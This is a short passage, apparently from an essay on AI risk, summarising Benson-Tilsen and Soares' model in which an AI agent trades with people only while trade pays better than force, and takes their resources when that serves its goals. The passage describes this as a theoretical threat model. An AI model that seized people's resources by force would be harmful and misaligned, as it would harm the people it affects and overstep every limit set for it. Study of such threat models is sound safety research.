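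Other writers expect an AI to trade with people instead of robbing them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, the agent trades, but only while trade brings in more than force would, which depends on how well people can defend themselves and on what the agent wants. A slight concern for people would not be enough to stop it from taking their resources. If the resources in a region improve the agent's results elsewhere by more than it could ever lose by changing that region, every best plan takes some of those resources.
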